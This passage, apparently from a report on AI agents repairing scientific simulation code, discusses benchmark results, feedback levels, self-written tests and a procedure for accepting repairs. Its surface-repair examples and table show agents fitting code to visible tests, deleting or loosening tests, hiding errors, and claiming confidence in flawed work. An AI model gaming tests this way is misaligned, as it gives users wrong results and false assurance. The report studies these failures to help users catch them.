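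The checks often didn't cover the actual fault. All 15 starting programs were wrong, but the checks flagged only three. For the seven tasks in the second row, the researchers had also planted one fault per task to test the checks. The checks caught all seven planted faults but flagged only one of the seven programs that had failed without a planted fault. Each planted fault targeted a rule that a check already covered, so planted faults can make a set of checks look much better than it is.

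The largest difference in the first row came from task 77, a molecular dynamics problem that the agent repaired twice with executable checks and never with written rules alone. But the starting program had already passed all five checks, and the agent found the faults with ordinary Python. It corrected the pressure calculation and the way particles leaving one side of the simulated box re-enter on the other. The checks may have helped by quickly confirming that other parts of the program were sound, or the two successful attempts may have been lucky. Without task 77, the two groups did equally well in that row.

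The gap was larger on the five development tasks, for which the researchers had improved the checks. But the same pattern appears there. In task 22, the checks covered rotations and passed, and the agent succeeded by correcting the code for translations. These five tasks are also among the 12 on which the groups tied, so the result depends on the starting program and the quality of the checks as well as on the task.

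Across the 15 tasks in the first two rows, executable checks increased processor time by 87%, though only from 13 minutes to 24 in total. They reduced the model's output by at least 4.9%, and by 31.2% on the differential equations. Ning and colleagues didn't record how long the checks took to write, which may be the largest burden on a user. The agent doesn't need a special tool to use the checks. When it was given their source code as an ordinary Python file, it repaired 15 of 16 programs on the first eight tasks, as many as it repaired with the dedicated command.

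Executable checks are therefore worth supplying when someone already has them or can write them quickly, but this experiment doesn't show that they reliably work better than clear written rules. The rules need to be correct in either form. Song and colleagues' verifier likewise helped with repair only as far as its specification was correct.

### Feedback from a person or another model

A person who reads the code can give more specific feedback than a check can. In *RECODE-H*, Miao, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much this detail matters. Their 102 tasks required agents to implement methods from computer science papers, mostly on machine learning, with up to ten rounds of feedback. At level 0, the agent could read the log but was told only that its code had failed. Level 1 added a short description of the error, level 2 explained its cause, level 3 described the correction in words,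 and level 4 supplied the correct code.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.4% | 45.1% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.8% | 26.5% | 43.1% | 49.0% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 16.7% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7% | 24.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 48.0% |

All four models gained more from being told what the error was and what caused it than from then being told the correction in words. Someone with limited time should therefore explain what is wrong and why before working out a detailed repair. GPT-5 still failed on 28.4% of the tasks when the feedback included the correct code.

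The "human" feedback came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which could see the correct program. A real reviewer of a new simulation has no correct program to consult, so these figures probably overstate how much such feedback would help.

In *Re⁴* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2025), one model expanded the problem and suggested methods, another wrote the program, and a third reviewed the code and its output twice without an answer to copy. After the reviews, the share of programs that ran without a fatal bug and produced actual numbers rose from 59% to 82% for DeepSeek R1, from 66% to 87% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 60% to 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures do not measure whether the numbers were right.

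Accuracy also improved on most problems. For fluid flow in a box with a moving lid, GPT-4.1 mini's average error fell from 42% to 5.7%. But Gemini's error on a shock wave problem rose slightly, from 6.4% to 7.0%. Cheng and colleagues compared the reviewed programs with first drafts, not with programs revised twice without a reviewer, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

In one of their problems, the reviewer's advice amounted to a physics check. The program had to find a dimensionless combination of laser and metal properties that predicted the depth of a hole. Some programs found combinations that fitted the data well but still had units, which made them physically meaningless. After the reviews, the programs properly enforced the requirement that the combination be dimensionless, and the success rate rose by up to 50 percentage points.

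### Tests that the model writes itself

If nobody supplies a check, the agent can write its own tests, but they may be wrong. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) asked four models from 2024 to write ten tests for each of a set of short Python exercises. Between 77% and 90% of the expected outputs were correct, depending on the model and the exercises. But only 44% to 59% of the exercises had all their expected outputs correct, so around half had at least one test that would reject a correct program.

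The models then had two rounds to repair their programs. This table shows the percentage of programs that passed an extended version of the HumanEval tests:

| Model | First draft | Repair with supplied tests | Repair with the model's own tests | Repair with execution traces only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
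| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

On easy exercises, all four models did worse after revising their code with their own tests than they had on their first drafts. Most first drafts were correct, so a failed test more often meant that the test was wrong, and the model then changed good code to satisfy it. On harder competition problems, more of the failures came from real bugs in the code, and GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 48.0% with its own tests.

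For the last column, the model still chose the inputs but didn't predict the outputs. It saw only the intermediate values from the run and judged whether they made sense. This did much less harm, but it also helped very little. An agent that isn't sure of the right answer may therefore do better to print intermediate values than to guess an expected result.

The opposite problem is a test that shares the program's mistake, as Kimi K3's did. *AI-for-Science Low-Code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises the tests along with the code, which is meant to reduce the reliance on any one test. Passing a test with more weight raises a program's score more, and a test gets more weight if the programs that pass it score better than those that fail it. With GPT-4o, the system raised the share of SciCode subproblems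 solved from 24.1% to 37.2%.

The scoring can't detect a mistake that most of the programs and tests share. If the programs all leave out the same force, a test that also leaves it out will gain weight. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their system has difficulty enforcing physical laws that the request doesn't state.

A more direct solution is to have a different model write the tests. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, using one to write finite element programs and the other to test them. The tester could see the specification and run the program, but couldn't read its source code. It sent comments back to the programmer, and only the tester could approve the final version. The best result with this setup was an estimated 88.8% chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed, compared with 78.8% for the best single agent.

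The separate tester may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers didn't run Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra as single agents. Their other results are still a good reason to choose the tester carefully. When the models worked without running any code, Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's.

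## Deciding whether to accept a repaired program

When a program passes every test the agent can run, the user still has to decide whether it is correct. Tests the agent has never seen are better evidence than the tests it used, because an agent can fit a repair to any test it can see.

### Visible and hidden tests

In *SWE-bench Science*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often repairs that look finished pass hidden tests. They took 119 tasks from 98 software projects on GitHub, in 20 fields from chemistry to civil engineering. In 52 tasks the agent repairs a known bug, in 49 it finds the cause of a strange result, and in 18 it connects parts of a program that don't yet work together. The projects average about 80,600 lines of code, and the largest has more than two million.

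The agent receives the code, a description of the problem, the scientific definitions it needs and some visible tests. After it submits a repair, the harness runs the hidden tests in a separate container. These tests change the scale of the data, the boundary conditions or the order of the inputs, partly to catch repairs that fit only the visible example.

| Model | Visible tests passed (average) | Hidden tests passed (average) | Tasks fully solved |
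|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.64% | 75.11% | 47.90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.00% | 73.16% | 42.02% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.32% | 75.57% | 40.34% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.32% | 66.34% | 35.29% |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.12% | 63.61% | 31.93% |
| Nex N2 | 93.28% | 61.89% | 24.37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.32% | 61.41% | 23.53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.64% | 51.79% | 14.29% |

Claude Opus 5's 96.64% and 47.90% aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average that gives partial credit and the second, in the last column, counts only repairs that pass every hidden test. An agent whose repairs each passed nine of ten hidden tests would average 90% but score zero in the last column, having solved no tasks.

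The average pass rate on the hidden tests was 75.11%. The fall from 96.64% to this figure comes from the change of tests, since both figures are averages. The further fall to 47.90% comes from requiring every hidden test to pass. In the tasks it failed, Claude Opus 5 passed about 52% of the hidden tests on average, so it left many programs partly repaired.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's repaired programs averaged 100% on the visible tests, so every program passed all of its visible tests. A user who relied on those tests would have accepted all 119 repairs, but 69 of them failed at least one hidden test.

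Some hidden tests would have passed without any repair, so even the hidden average slightly overstates the effect of repair. Claude Opus 5 got an average of 68.6% of each task's initially failing hidden tests to pass. It kept 97.4% of the initially passing ones passing, although this figure counts a task with no such tests as 100%.

Which model is best also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Sol passed slightly more hidden tests than Claude Opus 5 but fully solved fewer tasks (48 compared with 57). For someone who needs a correct simulation, the number of fully solved tasks matters more.

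All eight agents did better at finding the cause of a strange result than at repairing a known bug. Claude Opus 5 solved 65% of the diagnosis tasks and 38% of the repair tasks. The reason isn't clear, but a task that sounds like routine maintenance evidently needs at least as much checking.

### How the repairs failed

Task 002 comes from a chemistry program that adjusts a method of calculating electron behaviour to suit a particular molecule. The program converts the units of its spatial grid but mistakenly leaves those of a density cutoff unconverted. Programs usually use such a cutoff to ignore regions with few electrons.

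Suppose the grid changes from ångströms to bohrs, the atomic unit of length. One bohr is 0.529 ångströms, so length values grow by a factor of 1.89. Density is per unit of volume, so its values shrink by the cube of that factor, about 6.75. If the cutoff keeps its old value, it is now 6.75 times too high, and the program leaves out part of the molecule's outer region without giving an error message.

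Xu and colleagues don't report results for individual tasks, so it isn't known which agents repaired this one. The same is true of task 098, in which a weather-satellite program confuses metres with kilometres. But they did sort each agent's failures by hand into four mechanisms. The examples in this table are hypothetical, and the counts cover all the tasks:

| Mechanism | How it might look in task 002 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
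|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete science | The agent converts the cutoff with the factor for lengths | 24 | 18 |
| Surface repair | The agent adjusts the cutoff until the visible example gives the right answer | 2 | 13 |
| Incomplete repair | The agent converts the cutoff in one module but not in another that uses it | 21 | 21 |
| Failure to generalise | The repair works for the visible molecule but not for a different grid | 11 | 19 |

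Four more of Claude Opus 5's attempts failed because they didn't run or couldn't complete the evaluation.

The two categories overlap in practice. An agent that tunes a cutoff to fit one example has made a surface repair that will also fail to generalise. Together they account for 32 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 71 failures and 13 of Claude Opus 5's 58, so the difference between the models doesn't depend on how the researchers separated the two categories.

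Running the program on new inputs is a good way to find failures in these two categories. An incomplete repair may show up only when the whole program runs, and finding scientific errors requires a source other than the agent.

### Giving the agent more scientific information

Explaining the science to the agent might prevent some of the many failures that wrong science causes. Xu and colleagues tested this on 91 tasks, with and without material such as equations, expected properties, diagnoses and suggested repair strategies. Both versions of each task included the definitions the agent needed to understand it.

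| Model | Solved without the information | Solved with it | Solved only without it | Solved only with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 (36.26%) | 29 (31.87%) | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15 (16.48%) | 21 (23.08%) | 3 | 9 |

The information lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate and raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's. It may help weaker models more, as the researchers suggest, but results from two models aren't enough to establish that. Both differences could also be due to chance. If the information had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time.

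In some of the individual GPT-5.6 Sol cases the researchers also examined, the information supplied a useful constraint that wasn't in the code, such as a limiting case. In others, the agent settled on the supplied explanation too early or changed too much code. A repair that follows an expert's suggestion therefore needs the same checks as any other.

### When the tests are wrong

Existing tests can miss a scientific error for years. *AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025) has 244 tasks built from six widely used scientific programs, and experts looked for tests that were too weak or too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 44.0% of the tasks and 30.2% of the hardest ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 42.8% overall and GPT-4o 7.0%. These models are at least about a year old.

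One case concerns OpenMM, a molecular dynamics program. To calculate the electrical energy of a box of particles that repeats endlessly in every direction, OpenMM splits the energy into a short-range and a long-range part. The parameter `α` sets the split, so changing it shouldn't change the total. The agent put one charged particle in a box and found that the total changed by about 1.3 kilojoules per mole when `α` went from 3 to 4.

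OpenMM had left out the effect of the uniform background charge that makes the box neutral. The agent derived the missing term:

```
E = - Q² / (8 · ε₀ · V · α²)
```

`Q` is the total charge, `V` is the volume of the box and `ε₀` is a physical constant. With this term, the difference fell to about 0.001 kilojoules per mole. The agent then used a finer grid and stricter error tolerances, and the difference fell to about 0.00002. This last step helps in deciding whether to accept a small discrepancy. A discrepancy that shrinks as the calculation becomes more precise is probably numerical error, but if it stays the same, the physics may still be wrong.

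The existing tests had not required the energy to be independent of `α`, so they passed with or without the missing term.

A test can also reject a correct program. Scores for the strongest models on SciCode, the benchmark that Ning and colleagues used for their repair experiments, had stalled at about 60% of subproblems. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause a correct program to fail. They removed one problem that had no unique answer and corrected the others.

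Twelve models from 2026 solved 45% to 60% of the original subproblems and 84% to 98% of the corrected ones. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 58.2% to 98.3% on subproblems and from 23.4% to 92.2% on whole problems, which count as solved only if every subproblem passes. The models wrote these programs without running or repairing them.

Some of the defects are easy to repeat in one's own tests. One tolerance was so tight that ordinary rounding could make a correct program fail. One problem's reference answer had a sign error. The largest group of scientific defects, 77 in all, came from conventions that the problems didn't specify. In one, a matrix calculation had two valid answers that differed only in some signs, and the test accepted just one.

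Hu and colleagues judged that 78% of the defects that caused correct programs to be rejected required specialist knowledge to recognise. They reviewed their own corrections, so an outside check would be useful. The high scores on SciCode also depend on the background explanations it can supply with each problem. Without them, the share of whole problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 90.6% to 65.6%.

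SciCode now has a smaller role in comparisons between models. It was part of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* no longer lists it among the index's nine evaluations.

These defects are also a reason to treat the results from *SWE-bench Science* with some caution. Its tasks were all inspected by hand, but SciCode had defects even though scientists curated it. Nobody seems to have audited the newer benchmark the way SciCode was audited, so some of the repairs that failed its hidden tests may be correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.3% on corrected SciCode subproblems and 40.34% on SWE-bench Science. Defects are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because SciCode tasks involve writing one well-defined function at a time, while SWE-bench Science tasks require the agent to find a fault in a large project.

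### Results for newer models

As of early December 2026, no results seem to be available for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 on any of these three benchmarks. The best recent evidence comes from Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks such as running simulations, fitting models and analysing data. When the Terminal-Bench team released it in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 22.4%.

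Newer models do much better. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page shows GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 40%. On the 17 tasks from the physical sciences, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 60.8% and GPT-6 Astra 58.8%. The leaderboard doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

These figures may exaggerate the improvement. Reviewers selected tasks that were difficult for the best models of the time, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That lowers those models' scores, but a newer model may fail on different tasks. The tasks also aren't mainly repairs. Even so, a rise from 30% to 68% within weeks suggests that Xu and colleagues' results are already out of date for the strongest agents. Checks are still needed, since GPT-6 Astra failed almost a third of its attempts.

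### Projects with something to compare against

OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) reports that researchers successfully used agents to maintain, speed up or rewrite scientific software in eight projects, mostly in the life sciences. All eight used OpenAI's Codex, and three also used Anthropic's Claude Code. The teams said that agents made their work much faster, although resolving unusual cases and small numerical differences took longer than writing the first version.

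According to *From Implementation to Verification*, a 2026 blog post about the projects, one agent-assisted change made quality control for RNA sequencing 60 times faster. Another project rewrote a 20,000-line program for matching DNA or RNA fragments to a genome, and the new version agreed with the original 99.8% of the time.

Whether 99.8% agreement is good enough depends on what is in the other 0.2%. If the figure refers to individual fragments, the two programs would handle 100,000 fragments differently in a sample of 50 million. Those differences might be harmless ties between equally good matches, or might all fall in one gene that a researcher wants to study.

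OpenAI sells Codex and published these accounts itself, so they can't show how often such projects succeed. It has less reason to exaggerate the problems, and it reports that agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically valid and often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors. The strongest projects compared the agent's output with an external reference, such as an existing program or simulated data with known answers. A team that rewrites an old program already has such a reference, but someone who writes a new simulation may have to create one.

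### An acceptance procedure

Suppose the falling-object program reads a height in kilometres but treats it as metres. A visible test supplies a height of 0.020 and expects a speed of 19.81 metres per second. The agent adds this line:

```python
if h < 1: h = h * 1000     # convert km to m
```

The program now passes the test, but it treats a height of 2 kilometres as 2 metres and prints 6.26 instead of 198.09.

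**The user should hold back some tests before the agent starts.** The user should store them where the agent can't read them, as Xu and colleagues did, because the agent may otherwise fit its repair to them. These tests should also differ from the visible ones in more than their exact numbers. The repaired program here would pass a hidden test with a height of 0.030 but fail one with a height of 2. If the user sends the result of a hidden test back to the agent, that test becomes part of the feedback, so a few tests are worth keeping for the final decision only.

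**Varying the units, scales and boundary cases** can expose a surface repair even if nobody knows the right answers. Raising the height from 0.5 to 2 kilometres should double the speed, but the program's answer falls from 99.05 to 6.26. The program also fails at the boundary of the agent's condition, exactly 1 kilometre, where it prints 4.43 instead of 140.07.

A test that changes the units at only one scale can miss the error. The faulty program gives the same speed for 0.020 kilometres and 20 metres, as a correct program would, but it gives 6.26 for 2 kilometres and 198.09 for 2,000 metres. Any prepared physics checks should also run at several scales, since they can help in deciding whether to accept a repair even if they added little to the repair rate in Ning and colleagues' experiment.

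Comparing the repaired program with an independent solution may reveal errors that repeated checks can all miss. That solution could come from a hand calculation, an older program, a published result or a different numerical method.

A case described by Duston and colleagues shows the value of this. A model wrote the starting conditions for a simulation of a wormhole, which required summing a series of terms. It set the middle term to 0 instead of 1 and left out an absolute value, which gave some of the masses the wrong sign. The program's largest value for one quantity was 2.26, compared with 80.18 in the reference, and correcting two lines fixed the program.

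Without the reference, only some checks would have detected the error. The sum should be the same on both sides of the wormhole, but the faulty sum has opposite signs. A symmetry check on the geometry would still pass, because the geometry depends on the fourth power of the sum, which removes the signs. A check far from the wormhole would fail, because the sum approaches 0 there instead of 1.

A second model can make the same error as the first. In one SciCode problem, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all replaced the requested form of an equation with the usual textbook form when they lacked the background explanation, so their agreement would have been misleading. In another problem, the same three models produced three incompatible sets of equations, which would have warned a user that at least two were wrong.

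**Read the changes for suppressed errors.** A test can't reveal an error if the program hides it, as Gemini's program did in Sharma and Raman's ignition task. The tests may also never reach the code that hides it. The user should look for:

- code that catches an error and continues
- invalid values replaced with zero or a default
- results forced into an allowed range
- looser tolerances, or tests that the agent deleted or rewrote
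- conditions and constants with no physical explanation

The condition `h < 1` belongs in the last group, since nothing about a falling object changes at a height of 1. But an unusual operation may be needed, as the absolute value was in the wormhole program, so the user should ask for the physical reason behind an operation before removing it.

Most repairs are short enough to read. The reference repairs in *SWE-bench Science* add an average of 118 lines and delete 45. If an agent has rewritten thousands of lines to fix one fault, a reviewer can reasonably reject the change and ask for a smaller one.

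These checks work best in combination. Of every 100 repairs by DeepSeek V4 Pro that passed the visible tests, about 42 passed all the hidden ones. If a further check rejected 80% of the faulty programs and none of the correct ones, it would let through 42 correct programs and about 12 faulty ones, so an accepted program would have a 78% chance of being correct. A second check of the same quality would raise this to 95%, provided that the two don't tend to miss the same errors.

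If the program fails a check, a few more repair rounds may fix it, but further rounds soon become less useful. The agents that Duston and colleagues tested found most of their solutions within 20 to 60 actions, and longer runs mostly failed. When repair stalls, the user has to decide whether to restart or call an expert. Restarting makes sense when the agent keeps returning to the same bad repair, but the user knows what the program should do and has a reliable test.

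A restart won't help if nobody knows which answer is right. The user should consult an expert if two credible checks disagree, if the request doesn't say which scientific convention to use, or if there is no independent result to compare with. The expert should examine the test and the reference answer as well as the program. In SciCode, 33 of the scientific defects were wrong reference answers, and an agent told to match one would have had to break a correct program.
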